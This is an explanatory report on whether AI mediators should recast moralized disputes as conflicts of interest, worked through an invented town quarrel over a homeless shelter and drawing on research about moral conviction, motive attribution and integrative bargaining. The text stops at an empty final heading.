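# Should AI mediators reframe moralized disputes as conflicts of interest?

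## What it means to recast a moral quarrel as a clash of interests

In mediation, an impartial third party helps people in a dispute talk and negotiate but has no power to decide the outcome. The parties often describe each other as wicked, and one standard response is to turn the conversation from blame to what each side needs. Chatbots and other AI systems built on large language models now do some of this work in online disputes, political discussions and preparation for difficult meetings. The question is whether they should respond to moral accusations in the same way.

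The following example is invented and will be used throughout. A town council plans to open a forty-bed homeless shelter in an empty warehouse two streets from a primary school. Supporters call the opponents cruel, and opponents call the supporters reckless with children's safety. The two sides have practical questions to settle, such as the site, the number of beds, the opening hours and who pays for a warden on the route to school, but by the second public meeting hardly anyone is discussing them. A supporter tells the opponents, "You would let people freeze to protect your own comfort."

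A mediator could restate that sentence as an interest, as a value or as an allegation of wrongdoing:

- "You want the beds open before the cold weather, and you are afraid these objections will hold them up."
- "You believe the town has a duty to shelter anyone who would otherwise sleep outside, and that this duty outranks the neighbours' unease."
- "You are saying that the opponents know people could die, and are blocking the shelter anyway for their own convenience."

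Each is a fair reading of what she said, but they lead to different conversations. Talking about cold weather leads to a timetable. Talking about duty leads to an argument about what the town owes to whom, in which the opponents can cite a duty of their own, towards children. If the allegation is raised, the opponents may deny that they knew, or that comfort was their reason, and somebody may have to find out what is true. The interest version is the quickest route to a bargain, but it also leaves out the most, because it omits her complaint about the opponents' character.

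### Interests, values and accusations

In this report, a *conflict of interest* is a clash over who gets something, such as money, land, time or power. A town's quarrel over how to use a warehouse is one example. In everyday use, the phrase means that an official's or professional's private ties compromise a duty, as when a mediator in that quarrel has a sister who owns the warehouse. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution, follows the everyday use when it requires mediators to avoid conflicts of interest, such as a past relationship with one of the parties.

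A *value conflict* is a clash over what is right or important, whether or not it involves a resource. *Between a rock and a hard place* (Illes, 2021), a dissertation on mediating such conflicts, contrasts two workplace disputes. An employer can settle with an overworked employee by raising their pay, but offering a Muslim employee a higher salary to stop wearing her hijab at work may provoke moral outrage.

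A dispute becomes *moralized* when at least one party sees the other's position or character as morally wrong. This can happen in either kind of conflict, but it doesn't have to. Two people can disagree deeply about what a town owes its poorest residents and still respect each other. A squabble over a small refund becomes moralized once the buyer calls the seller a thief. The shelter dispute combines competing interests in land and money, a disagreement about duties, and accusations.

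*Interest reframing* means restating a moralized dispute in terms of what each party needs or stands to gain and lose. The idea comes from *Getting to Yes*, the negotiation manual by Roger Fisher and William Ury (with Bruce Patton in the second edition). *Principled Negotiation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, presents their method as a third path between taking a hard line and giving way to preserve the relationship. Its central distinction is between a position, which is what a party demands, and the interests that led to the demand. For example, a party whose position is "No shelter in that warehouse" may want children to walk to school without trouble, which a warden, a different entrance or later opening hours might also achieve.

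One of the 21 professionals interviewed for *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) retold a story that mediators use to teach the distinction. Two people want the same orange. The obvious compromise is to cut it in half, but asking each of them why they want it shows that one wants the pulp and the other the rind, so both can have all of what they want. Neither person in the story, however, thinks the other is wicked for wanting the orange. Asking why also doesn't always reveal an interest. If a mediator asks an opponent of the shelter why she objects, she may say that children come first, which is a value, or that the council lied about the site, which is an accusation.

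Two other techniques look similar. One is *moral reframing*, which means arguing for a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. For example, someone might appeal to the opponents' concern for protection by telling them that a town that protects its vulnerable should start with people sleeping in doorways. In *Can AI help reduce prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o this way in individual conversations about transgender rights, tailored to each participant's morals. A mediator should not attempt this, because it is persuasion towards one side.

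*Softening the tone* is meant to remove the insult and keep the message, but it can unintentionally change the substance of a complaint. One mediator in the study by Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined a "tone-meter" for separated parents. Her example was a message that swore at the other parent and said they knew perfectly well whose turn it was to collect the children. The tool would turn it into a brief, friendly note saying that the sender had thought the other parent was collecting them. This removes the claim that the other parent knew, along with the swearing, so a charge of deliberate neglect becomes a possible mix-up.

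### Why compromise can feel like betrayal

These disputes are hard because the people in them hold what psychologists call moral convictions. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, define a moral conviction as an attitude that its holder takes to reflect core beliefs about right and wrong. They distinguish it from preferences, such as a taste in music, and from conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. Americans think it wrong to drive on the left in the United States but acceptable in Britain, whereas people with a moral conviction think it applies everywhere, regardless of the law or majority opinion.

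Researchers measure conviction by asking people questions such as how far their feelings about an issue connect to their core moral beliefs, usually on a five-point scale. Conviction therefore comes in degrees and can differ between people on the same issue. One opponent of the shelter may simply dislike noise at night, while another believes the council is wronging children. Across 21 issues, people with stronger convictions were more inclined to see their view as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and as true for everyone (0.44). They also feel obliged to act on it and that they have less choice in the matter.

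Compromise on a moral question can feel like betrayal because people may not think the duty at stake is theirs to give away. Someone who agrees to split a bill gives up some of her own money, but someone who believes that the town has a binding duty to people without homes thinks that meeting halfway would fail those people. Illes reports that disputants often regard the mere idea of negotiating over values as a betrayal of principle. Sacred values are the extreme case, since their holders will not exchange them for any material benefit. Bargaining behaviour fits this pattern. In economic games that Delton and colleagues adapted to represent political compromises, players who held their position with moral conviction bargained more aggressively, and compromised less, against someone they thought disagreed with them.

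A second finding in the review by Skitka and colleagues is more awkward for mediators, because much of what they offer is a fair procedure. Bauman and Skitka gave some participants, but not others, a say in a group decision about a charitable donation. Participants thought it fairer to have a say. But among those with strong moral convictions about abortion, having a say made no difference to how fair they judged the decision itself. Their judgment depended only on whether the charity's aims matched their own stance.

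Much of this evidence compares people who already differ in moral conviction. It shows that people with strong moral convictions bargain badly, but not whether they would bargain better if a mediator got them talking about beds and opening hours.

### What mediators may do, and the forms AI mediators take

Under the *Model Standards*, the parties control both the process and the outcome, and a mediator may not undermine that control to raise the settlement rate. Mediators must be impartial and should not treat anyone differently because of their values and beliefs. They may not knowingly misrepresent a material fact. If they learn of domestic abuse, they must take appropriate steps, which can include ending the mediation. The *Model Standards* list both identifying interests and understanding different perspectives as purposes of mediation, and include reaching agreement only "when desired".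 The rules lack the force of law unless a court or regulator adopts them, and their drafters in 2005 had human mediators in mind.

These rules allow plenty of interest reframing. A mediator may ask the supporter whether the timetable is her main worry. But telling the opponents that she is *only* worried about the timetable misreports her view and comes close to manipulation.

An *AI mediator* is an AI system that helps the parties to a dispute or deliberation communicate or agree but cannot impose an outcome. Researchers have built several kinds.

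Some AI mediators join a chat as a third participant. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had people play a seller in a dispute with an angry customer over a basketball jersey. A small language model followed the conversation and rated the need to intervene from one to ten. When the rating passed seven, a larger model wrote a message to both parties. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, divided the task similarly for hostile arguments on Reddit. A model first judges the fairness and emotional course of the exchange, then writes calming messages to steer it.

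Others suggest changes to a message before the writer sends it. Nautilus reported that Lisa Argyle and colleagues developed an AI chat assistant for divisive political conversations because human facilitators, though somewhat successful, would cost too much to deploy across social media. The assistant suggests slight changes, which aim to make people feel understood, not to change their opinions, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's entry *empathy assistant*.

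A third kind drafts statements meant to express a group's collective view. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which also refines the statements it drafts. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* that it also tries to preserve the minority's criticisms.

Finally, some tools prepare one person in private. Bergen and Kraus (2026) tested one in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, using a role-played quarrel between roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. The system talks with one roommate for eight to ten minutes about preferences, possible trades and how the others may see things, then writes a report for a human mediator. It has no information about what the other roommates want. Preparation doesn't have to aim at a deal. Willis (2026) argues in *Bridging the Divide* that language models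 can give people a low-risk place to rehearse arguments and explore opposing views. CONSIDER, the prototype that Hohnen-Ford and colleagues built, draws out a user's view on a subject such as abortion and then argues against it from a rival set of values.

The form of mediation determines who can object to a reframing. If an AI mediator tells the whole meeting that the supporter wants beds before winter, she can correct it immediately, and the opponents hear the correction. If a tool instead suggests new wording for her message, she can refuse it, but the opponents never learn what she first wrote. If the reframing happens in a private preparation session, the opponents may hear none of the exchange.

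### The rival answers

One answer is that AI mediators should reframe by default, because talking about interests lowers hostility and uncovers deals. Hale and Gratch conclude that their AI mediator promoted an "interest-focused strategy". It suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, against 7% for human mediators without professional training. The sellers' messages became less negative after the AI stepped in, but not significantly so after the human mediators did. The AI's focus on trades was partly prompted, since the researchers had asked all the mediators, human and AI, to help find agreements that benefited both sides, and had shown them how much each party cared about each issue. But the humans proposed far fewer trades with the same instructions and information.

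There is also support from human mediation. Illes cites experiments by Kouzakova and colleagues in which parties told to steer away from values and back to interests felt less personally involved and saw more common ground. She also cites mediation success rates of 70% in conflicts over resources and 50.4% in conflicts over ideology. These rates come from different disputes, so they don't show that describing an ideological dispute as one over resources would make it easier to resolve.

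Others hold that AI mediators should leave moral disputes in moral terms, because interest reframing misdescribes what is at stake. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues argue that some moral disagreements have no principled middle ground, since coherent moral frameworks support both sides. They criticize chatbots designed to move users towards the middle of an opinion scale. A person who moves from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered or may just be tired of the conversation, so the designers risk mistaking weakened conviction for better thinking. This criticism is aimed at tools that moderate opinions, and interest reframing can leave opinions unchanged. But it also applies to any mediator that treats a signed deal as proof that the moral question is resolved.

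The jersey dispute shows what this recasting can miss. The AI mediator suggested in one proposal that the buyer post a brief apology and the seller remove a review and give 20% store credit. That is sensible in a game where each party has assigned points to an apology, but people who believe they were wronged may not value an apology that comes with store credit. Some mediators therefore advise addressing the values directly. Prein, whose advice Illes discusses, recommends that parties tell each other about their divergent views. Illes points out that nobody had tested this in value conflicts, and that it could harden people's positions by making their differences more obvious.

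The remaining answer is to reframe only under certain conditions. For disputes that mix values and resources, Illes describes a workshop in which the parties discuss their values so that they can bargain over the resources afterwards. In the town, the parties would spend an evening discussing what the council owes to homeless people and to schoolchildren before anyone mentioned opening hours. Garcia Ayala and colleagues suggest a further condition, that the stated interests be genuine. They imagined an AI tool that charts each side's demands on a screen during a business mediation. If a lawyer made an extreme demand in order to wreck the talks, the tool would display it as equal to the clients' real needs. This was only a design exercise, but any mediator that takes every demand at face value could make the same mistake.

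The conditional answer is easy to accept in general but hard to apply, because the mediator has to know what the dispute is about in the middle of an angry conversation. The supporter who talked about people freezing could sincerely have meant any of the three things the mediator might take the remark to mean.

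## Finding out whether a dispute is about interests, values or a wrong

Mediators normally work out what a dispute is about before they try to settle it. In the procedure Illes describes, this starts at intake, before the first full session. Later the mediator lists what each party wants and asks the parties whether the list is complete and correctly worded. If the mediator is reframing the dispute in terms of interests, this check lets a party say that an accusation has been written down as a preference.

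Some mediators don't analyse a conflict before choosing their techniques. When Illes and two colleagues interviewed 19 Dutch mediators about value conflicts, 11 said they based their choice on an analysis of the conflict, seven on what suited their personality and four on intuition (they could give more than one reason). Three used the same tactics in every dispute, as an AI mediator would if it answered every moral accusation with a question about interests.

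### Resources, values and wrongs

Daniel Druckman and colleagues, whose scheme Illes uses, placed disputes on a continuum from pure resource conflicts to pure value conflicts. Most real disputes are mixed, since a quarrel about money usually includes beliefs about the right way to share it. In the shelter dispute, the question of who pays for the warden is near the resource end, and the question of whether the town owes a bed to people from elsewhere is near the value end. The number of beds falls between them, because each bed costs money and also keeps someone from sleeping outside.

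So it makes more sense to place each issue on the continuum than the whole dispute. It also helps to know how the issues are connected. Druckman and Zechmeister proposed in *Conflict of interest and value dissensus* that conflicts over scarce resources intensify when the parties derive their positions explicitly from a disagreement about values. Supporters who want forty beds because the warehouse holds forty can probably accept thirty-five, but if they want forty because forty people sleep outside, accepting thirty-five means abandoning five of them.

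In *Value Differences and Conflict Resolution*, Druckman, Broome and Korper compared ways of handling disputes that mix values and interests. Parties resolved more issues when they discussed their values first, or dealt with their interests separately, than when their interests followed directly from their values. A mediator must be able to tell values from interests to use either approach.

The continuum has no obvious place for a claim that someone did wrong. "The council lied about the site" is a claim about what particular people did and what they knew. It is not a demand for a resource, and it doesn't reveal a difference in values, since the councillors presumably also think that lying to residents is wrong. Neither shorter opening hours nor a discussion of moral outlooks would answer it.

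*The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions* (2000), a paper on negotiation, distinguishes conflicting interests from conflicting ideas about intellective problems, which have a correct answer, and evaluative problems, which call for judgment. An accusation often involves both kinds of problem. For example, there is a correct answer to whether the council had chosen the warehouse before it consulted residents, but whether that made the consultation a sham is partly a matter of judgment.

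### Disputes in disguise

The language people use is a poor guide to the kind of dispute they are in. In *Persuasive Arguments and Beating Around the Bush in Negotiations*, Harinck (2004) studied how negotiators avoid stating their real motives. According to Illes, negotiators did this more often in resource conflicts than in value conflicts, for strategic reasons. A homeowner who admits she is worried about the price of her house gives the other side something to exploit. If she says instead that children come first, she sounds unable to compromise. Someone who really puts children first has less reason to hide it, since saying so already makes her look firm.

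Illes suggests that a party who gives way when holding out becomes more expensive may have been disguising an interest as a value. Some of the mediators she interviewed threatened to end the mediation, so that the parties would lose the fees they had already paid, or warned them about the expense of going to court. Research on sacred values suggests that such threats should backfire, yet the mediators tended to get good results. Perhaps those parties had never been defending a value. But Illes also suggests that people with genuine values might settle because they hate losing money they have already spent, and because a threat gives them an excuse ("my hands were tied") to settle without feeling that they have betrayed anything. Giving in under pressure therefore doesn't prove that the principle was insincere. Applying such pressure would also be a bad test for an AI mediator to use, because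 it undermines the parties' control over the outcome.

A practical complaint can also hide a moral one. One mediator told Illes about a Dutch family who complained of noise from their Russian neighbours, who often had relatives to stay. The Dutch family's real objection was that nobody had warned them, which they took as a discourtesy, while the Russian family thought it natural to have a house full of relatives. The families agreed that the Russians would give notice of visits and the Dutch would tell them when the noise became a problem. Negotiating quiet hours would have left the Dutch family's real objection unaddressed. In another of Illes's cases, such a negotiation could have been dangerous, because the neighbour complaining about noise was in fact reporting domestic violence.

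### Is the other side as bad as it looks?

A mediator who hears one party call the other evil also needs to know roughly how often such judgments are right. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, studied this with American partisans, Israelis and Palestinians. They asked 285 Democrats and Republicans how much "love" and "hate" motivate a party when it clashes with its rival. Half rated their own party and half rated the other. "Love" meant empathy, compassion and kindness towards the party's own members, and "hate" meant dislike, indifference and hatred towards its rival.

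The researchers also interviewed 497 Israelis by telephone and 1,266 Palestinians face to face. They asked why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets from it, and whether the motive was love of their own side or hatred of the other. The table gives the average ratings from these three studies by Waytz and colleagues.

| Who answered | Whose motives they rated | Love | Hate |
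|---|---|---|---|
| US partisans (scale of 1 to 7) | Own party | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| US partisans (scale of 1 to 7) | Other party | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis (scale of 1 to 4) | Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis (scale of 1 to 4) | Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians (scale of 1 to 4) | Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Palestinians (scale of 1 to 4) | Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups thought their own side acted more from love and the other side more from hate. Waytz and colleagues call this the *motive attribution asymmetry*. They describe it as a bias, meaning a tendency in how people answer rather than a proven error.

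Because Israelis and Palestinians answered the same questions, we can compare each side's view of the other with the other's view of itself. Israelis rated Palestinian hatred at 3.27, almost exactly as Palestinians did. But they rated Palestinian love at only 2.23, while Palestinians rated it at 3.34. Palestinians rated Israeli hatred far higher than Israelis did. So people may overestimate their opponents' hostility, or they may judge it about right and overlook the attachment that goes with it. Neither side's self-description is a neutral measure, since people have reasons to flatter their own side.

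The supporter in the shelter dispute is accusing her opponents of indifference rather than hatred. In the American study, the researchers counted indifference as one of the "hate" items, and the pattern held when they analysed the items separately. But they asked about indifference to the rival party, not to a third group such as people without homes.

These judgments are associated with reluctance to negotiate. Among another 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hate than to love were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of -0.23) and less likely to expect an agreement that was good for both sides (-0.21). They were also slightly less likely to say they would vote for a two-state deal in which both governments apologized (-0.15). The correlations are modest and don't show whether the judgments or the reluctance came first.

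In the last study, Waytz and colleagues offered some of 331 American partisans a $12 bonus for judging the other party's motives accurately. Without the offer, people rated hate as a stronger motive than love for the other party (5.27 versus 3.89). With it, they rated love higher than hate (4.70 versus 4.35). The offer also made people somewhat more optimistic that the parties could resolve their differences, but it did not significantly change their willingness to negotiate.

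Another reason for caution is that participants knew the researchers would compare their answers with those of the other party. The bonus therefore rewarded them for predicting how their opponents describe themselves, which people can do without believing the description. A mediator who asks "How would they explain it?" may get a kinder answer than one who asks "Why are they doing this?", but the kinder answer doesn't mean that the party is ready to bargain.

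Only about a fifth of the Americans in those studies were Republicans, although Waytz and colleagues found the same result in both parties. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* (Hughes and Stewart, 2025) replicated the result in two larger American samples, of 635 and 641 people, the second of which was 43% Republican. The result held when 500 people from the second sample answered again three months later. People who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more harshly, but they did not judge their own party's motives any better. In the first sample, threats to resources and threats to values each showed this same pattern. This suggests that people may see malice in their opponents whether they fear for their money or for their principles, so an accusation of malice does not by itself place a dispute at the value end of the continuum.

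People misjudge the other side's feelings and views as well as its motives. Lees, Cikara and Druckman (2024), in *Why partisans feel hated*, note that American partisans misjudge how much the other side hates them. *Illusory interparty disagreement* (2024) reports that Democrats and Republicans largely agree on which hate speech should be censored first but don't know it. Republicans, for example, underestimated how much censorship of antisemitic speech Democrats wanted.

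Correcting such mistakes can change people's own views. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* (2025) describes research in which the vast majority of both Jews and Arabs opposed violence, while each group thought the other was less opposed to it. Jewish and Arab citizens became more opposed to violence themselves when researchers told them how strongly the other group opposed it. Part of what looks like a value conflict may therefore be a mistake about what the other side values. In the town, a mediator could ask every opponent privately whether the council should do more for people sleeping outside, and tell the supporters how many said yes.

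Sometimes, though, the hostility is real. Weisel and Böhm, in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, had sports fans and supporters of political parties choose between keeping money, helping their own group and disadvantaging a rival one. They found that hatred could also play an important part in such conflicts, whereas earlier research had suggested that people join them mainly out of love for their own group. The role of hatred depended on how bitter the rivalry was, whether it had a moral basis and what the hostile act was. As Hughes and Stewart summarize the results, people were more likely to act on hostility by withholding a benefit from the rivals than by actively harming them, and most reliably so between political groups.

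This research can't show whether a particular accusation is true. People may overestimate malice in general and still be right about one councillor. Good motives also don't rule out wrongdoing. A parent who opposes the shelter purely out of love for her children may still have spread a false story about the people who would sleep there.

### How far the quarrel has gone

Two disputes over the same mix of resources and values can differ greatly. *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* (Lyreskog, Wilkinson et al., 2025) uses the term *radical moral disagreement* for moral conflicts that resist ordinary dialogue and democratic procedures. It identifies seven typical features, though a conflict need not have all of them. The shelter examples below are illustrations that do not come from the paper.

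- *Collision.* Incompatible views meet where people need a common decision, and putting it off also favours one side. While the council hesitates, the warehouse stays shut.
- *Intransigence.* The disagreement continues even when everyone means well and has plenty of time, and it can outlast the decision. Some opponents would still object years after the shelter opened.
- *Intensity.* People tie the issue to who they are, so a compromise can feel like a personal threat.
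- *Polarisation.* Opinions drift into two camps. Residents who would accept twenty beds find that they have to be for or against.
- *Censure.* People treat the opposing view as illegitimate and try to shut it out, for instance by asking the chair to refuse any question about crime.
- *Social disruption.* The quarrel spreads through the community, and the school's parents' association splits.
- *Contested epistemologies.* The sides disagree about whose evidence counts. One trusts the police figures, and the other trusts only the homelessness charity.

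Nearly all of these are matters of degree, and Lyreskog and colleagues set no threshold at which a disagreement becomes radical. They also argue that the topic doesn't determine whether a disagreement is radical. Abortion may be a radical disagreement in one place and not in another. Even the war in Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* over which end of an egg to break could qualify if the people involved experienced it as a struggle over tradition or freedom. An AI mediator therefore could not rely on a list of dangerous subjects.

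The features come from conceptual analysis rather than measurements of real disputes, so they are better used as prompts for a mediator than as a score. A dispute's features can also change from one meeting to the next. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues, who draw on this account for their CONSIDER prototype, add that the same clash of values can go well or badly depending on how people discuss it. A mediator's first few responses may therefore change the dispute the mediator is trying to diagnose.

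### Questions a mediator can ask

A mediator at a public meeting about a homeless shelter has to ask the parties what their priorities are, because no one will supply a list like the one Hale and Gratch gave the mediator in the jersey experiment. Three questions would help.

The mediator can ask whether any offer would change a person's mind. If the supporter would accept a different building that opened by November, the site is negotiable for her. If she rejects every plan that leaves someone outside, she is defending a value. An opponent who would accept the warehouse with a separate entrance and a warden has revealed an interest, even if he has so far spoken only of the sanctity of childhood. The mediator should leave the offer open and not name a sum of money, because suggesting payment can offend someone who holds a sacred value. It is also better to ask each side separately. People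 disguise their interests partly because being candid leaves them open to exploitation, and they have less to fear if the mediator promises not to pass the answer on.

*What would the other side have to admit?* This question is meant to bring out accusations. A person who only wants a later opening hour may have no admission to ask for. An opponent might want the council to admit that it chose the warehouse before it asked the residents. The supporter might want the opponents to admit that sleeping outside in January can kill people, which most of them could do without giving up their objections. Or she might want them to admit that they knew this and didn't care. That is a much more serious charge, and the mediator cannot resolve it by softening the wording.

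*Which facts do you disagree about?* Some can be checked. The council's minutes may show when it chose the site, and someone can count the people sleeping outside. It is harder to establish whether the shelter would make the walk to school more dangerous, because that is a prediction, and Lyreskog and colleagues warn that disputes about the future may be practically impossible to resolve. It helps to ask both sides which sources they would trust before anyone produces a figure. Otherwise each side may accept only the evidence that supports its position. Agreeing on the facts may not settle the moral question, since two people can accept the same estimate of the risk and disagree about whether the town should take it.

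The mediator can then read the results back to both sides. It might list the warden and the opening hours as matters for bargaining, the town's duty to people from elsewhere as a matter for discussion, and the date on which the council chose the site as a fact to check. The parties can object to any of this. If the mediator has listed the consultation under "better communication", an opponent can reply that what the council said was clear but false.

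## How recasting a dispute in terms of interests works, and what experiments found

Once both sides have accepted the mediator's list of what is open to bargaining, the mediator can look for a deal. The other side can only accept or reject a demand such as "no shelter in that warehouse". But the interests behind the demand usually have several parts, and interest reframing makes use of the fact that the two sides rarely care equally about each part.

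### From a demand to a trade

The mediator starts by asking why each side makes its demands. In the town, most opponents are worried about the walk to school and about trouble outside the building at night. The supporters want people indoors before winter. They also want seats on the board that will run the shelter, because they fear a hostile board would gradually cut beds until it closed.

The mediator then splits the dispute into issues that the parties can settle separately, and asks how much each one matters to each side. One way to do this is to have each side divide 100 points among the issues. Suppose they answer like this:

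| Issue | Supporters want | Opponents want | Supporters' points | Opponents' points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beds | 40 | 10 | 55 | 15 |
| Distance from the school | The warehouse, two streets away | A building a mile away | 10 | 50 |
| Security | A night porter | A night guard, and a warden on the school route | 10 | 25 |
| Board seats | A majority | A majority | 25 | 10 |

The obvious compromise is to meet halfway on everything, with 25 beds, a building half a mile away, a warden but no guard, and equal numbers on the board. If halfway is worth half the points, each side gets 50, for a total of 100.

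A *trade-off across issues*, which negotiation researchers call logrolling, raises the joint total from 100 to 155. The supporters get their way on beds and board seats, which gives them 55 + 25 = 80 points. The opponents get their way on distance and security, which gives them 50 + 25 = 75. The town gets a forty-bed shelter a mile from the school, with a guard and a warden, and a board on which the supporters have a majority.

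The improvement comes entirely from the difference in priorities. If the opponents had given each issue the same points as the supporters did, every way of dividing the four issues between them would have totalled 100. *Resolving Conflicts Between People and Over Time in the Transformation Toward Sustainability* says that, in general, a compromise is the best both parties can do when their interests are directly opposed, and that trades are better than a compromise only when their priorities differ.

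The joint total is uncertain because nobody knows whether a supporter's point is worth as much as an opponent's. But the case for the trade doesn't depend on the total, because each side prefers the trade to meeting halfway. The mediator has to get the priorities right, though. A deal that gave the supporters distance and security, and the opponents beds and board seats, would be worth only 20 points to the supporters and 25 to the opponents, much worse than splitting every issue.

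Negotiators often miss trades of this kind. Pietroni et al. (2008) describe *fixed-pie perception*, the assumption that the other side wants the same things and values them in the same way. Supporters who care most about the number of beds may assume that the opponents' real aim is to cut it, so they never think to offer a different building.

Parties can settle some issues without a trade. Folberg, Golann and colleagues (2010), in *Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation*, note that the method in *Getting to Yes* also relies on objective criteria for joint decisions. For example, fire regulations might determine how many beds a building can hold.

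The points also leave out power, which critics cited in *Conflict in intensive care units* say principled negotiation underplays. If the council can open the warehouse without the opponents' agreement, the supporters have little reason to accept a building a mile away. The table also assigns no points to the people who would sleep in the shelter.

### When the opponents reject any shelter

Now suppose the opponents object on principle. They believe a town wrongs people by housing them without requiring them to seek treatment, and they would believe this even if the shelter were ten miles from the nearest school. Making the shelter safer or more remote wouldn't address their objection, so they now assign no points to distance or security and all 100 to whether a shelter opens.

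The trade that was worth 80 and 75 points is now worth 80 and 0. Meeting halfway fails too, because the opponents object to any shelter, even one with 25 beds. If the council drops the plan, the opponents get 100 points and the supporters get nothing, because without a shelter there are no beds or board seats. No package gives both sides something they want, which fits Pietroni et al.'s point that the fixed-pie perception is sometimes accurate.

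The mediator could try adding something new to the deal, such as money for the school, but material offers to people defending a principle can make a dispute worse.

Some people who refuse a deal on principle become more flexible when holding out would leave them worse off. In research by Tenbrunsel and colleagues that Illes describes, negotiators with a good alternative to a deal treated their values as sacred, while those with a poor alternative were willing to trade them.

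A mediator also shouldn't average the points within a group. If a third of the opponents reject any shelter and the rest worry about the road, the average describes neither view. The trade might satisfy the worried majority and leave the others as opposed as before.

### The same quarrel with a different motive

To find out whether values themselves make bargaining harder, researchers have kept the disagreement constant and varied the reason for it.

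*Coping with conflict* compared arguing about whether subletting an apartment is fair with arguing about whether it is profitable. Male students at Leiden University each chose a side for or against subletting, then exchanged arguments by webcam with an opponent, who was actually a prerecorded actor. Among the 36 men with usable data, testosterone rose after the argument about profit but not after the argument about fairness. The researchers interpret a rise as a sign that a man feels able to cope with a contest, but this is an indirect measure and the sample was tiny.

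In *At the Heart of a Conflict*, Kouzakova and colleagues (2013) recorded cardiovascular responses and found a pattern associated with threat in value conflicts and one associated with challenge in resource conflicts. People in value conflicts also became more concerned with avoiding losses. These results fit the same group's 2012 experiments, in which people felt more personally involved and saw less common ground when a disagreement appeared to come from values.

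In *The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions*, Harinck, De Dreu and Van Vianen found that people negotiating about interests made more trade-offs and reached higher joint outcomes than people negotiating about matters of judgment or fact. A field study by the same team produced the same result.

Surprisingly, they also found that people negotiating about interests had a stronger fixed-pie perception than people negotiating about matters of judgment, and were less motivated to cooperate. So the advantage of negotiating about interests doesn't seem to come from goodwill. People may see more easily what to exchange when they are arguing about money or beds. If so, a mediator could recast the shelter dispute successfully without making the two sides like each other any better.

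But these experiments don't quite test what a mediator does. The researchers gave people a motive at the start, whereas a mediator meets people who already hold a moral position and tries to move the conversation off it. People who began by arguing about morals may not act as they would in a dispute about money just because someone starts asking about money. Kouzakova and colleagues came closest to testing this when they instructed parties to shift from values back to interests. The benefits Illes reports from that experiment are changes in people's feelings and perceptions, not better deals.

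### Choosing hotel sites

*Activating an integrative mindset improves the subjective outcomes of value-driven conflicts* (Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel, 2022) examined satisfaction as well as bargaining. The researchers asked 253 people to each play the manager of a travel company. The government wanted the company and a rival to agree on four of twelve possible sites for new hotels.

Half the participants received a company code of values that endorsed sustainable travel. The other half received market research showing that the company's customers wanted nightlife. Both documents led participants to prefer central sites and came with three priorities of unequal weight and a table scoring every site. The rival preferred remote sites, either to protect local traditions or because its customers wanted seclusion.

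The rival was a computer program. It opened with an offer directly opposed to the participant's, made a second unattractive offer, and then proposed the best available trade, unless the participant had already done so. Before bargaining, about half the participants read advice that the researchers had written to produce an "integrative mindset". The advice was to treat the other party as a partner, be curious about its needs, and look for unusual solutions.

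The researchers analyzed satisfaction only among the 191 people who had reached the best available deal. These people had equally good results and differed only in their motive and in whether they had read the advice. The table shows their average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Motive | Without the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Company values | 4.79 | 5.22 |
| Customer demand | 5.47 | 5.32 |

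Without the advice, people bargaining for values were clearly less happy with the deal, but the gap almost disappeared when the advice was given. An exploratory analysis found a similar pattern for respect for the other party. Among people bargaining for values, agreement with statements such as "it was easy to see the other party as a person of equal worth" rose from 5.40 without the advice to 5.84 with it.

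The advice did not lead them to make better trades. Schuster and colleagues divided the rival's gain from each participant's later offers by the participant's own loss, so a figure above 1 meant the participant was creating joint value. People bargaining for values averaged 0.71 without the advice and 0.67 with it, while people bargaining for customers averaged 0.67 without it and 0.81 with it. The researchers describe the latter change as an improvement, but the evidence is weak because the difference between the two groups' responses was not statistically significant (p = 0.088) and the margin of error for the improvement included zero.

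Without the advice, the figures were 0.71 and 0.67, so there was no sign that a value motive reduced trading. Schuster and colleagues had expected it to, based on their earlier work with the same task. They suggest that online participants may not have studied the scores closely enough for a difference to appear. They did replicate the lower satisfaction and the preference for compromise among people bargaining for values. Of the eight sites each participant proposed over two rounds, people bargaining for values chose an average of 2.68 that neither company had wanted, compared with 1.71 for the others.

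This seems odd, because people with moral motives are supposed to dislike compromise. Schuster and colleagues favour the explanation that such people try to limit the harm on each issue rather than look for the best overall result. In the town, they might accept 25 beds half a mile from the school but refuse to "sell" the location in return for the beds. Each side would then get 50 points, when they could have had 80 and 75. If the mediator proposes the trade, it may help to explain how the trade protects what each side cares about before showing anyone the totals.

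The point totals may also mislead, because they measure how well people pursued the priorities that the researchers gave them. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that an objectively optimal deal may seem morally worse to the person who has to accept it. A supporter who turns down an extra 30 points to avoid giving up a principle may fully understand the trade-off she is making.

### Thinking well of the other side

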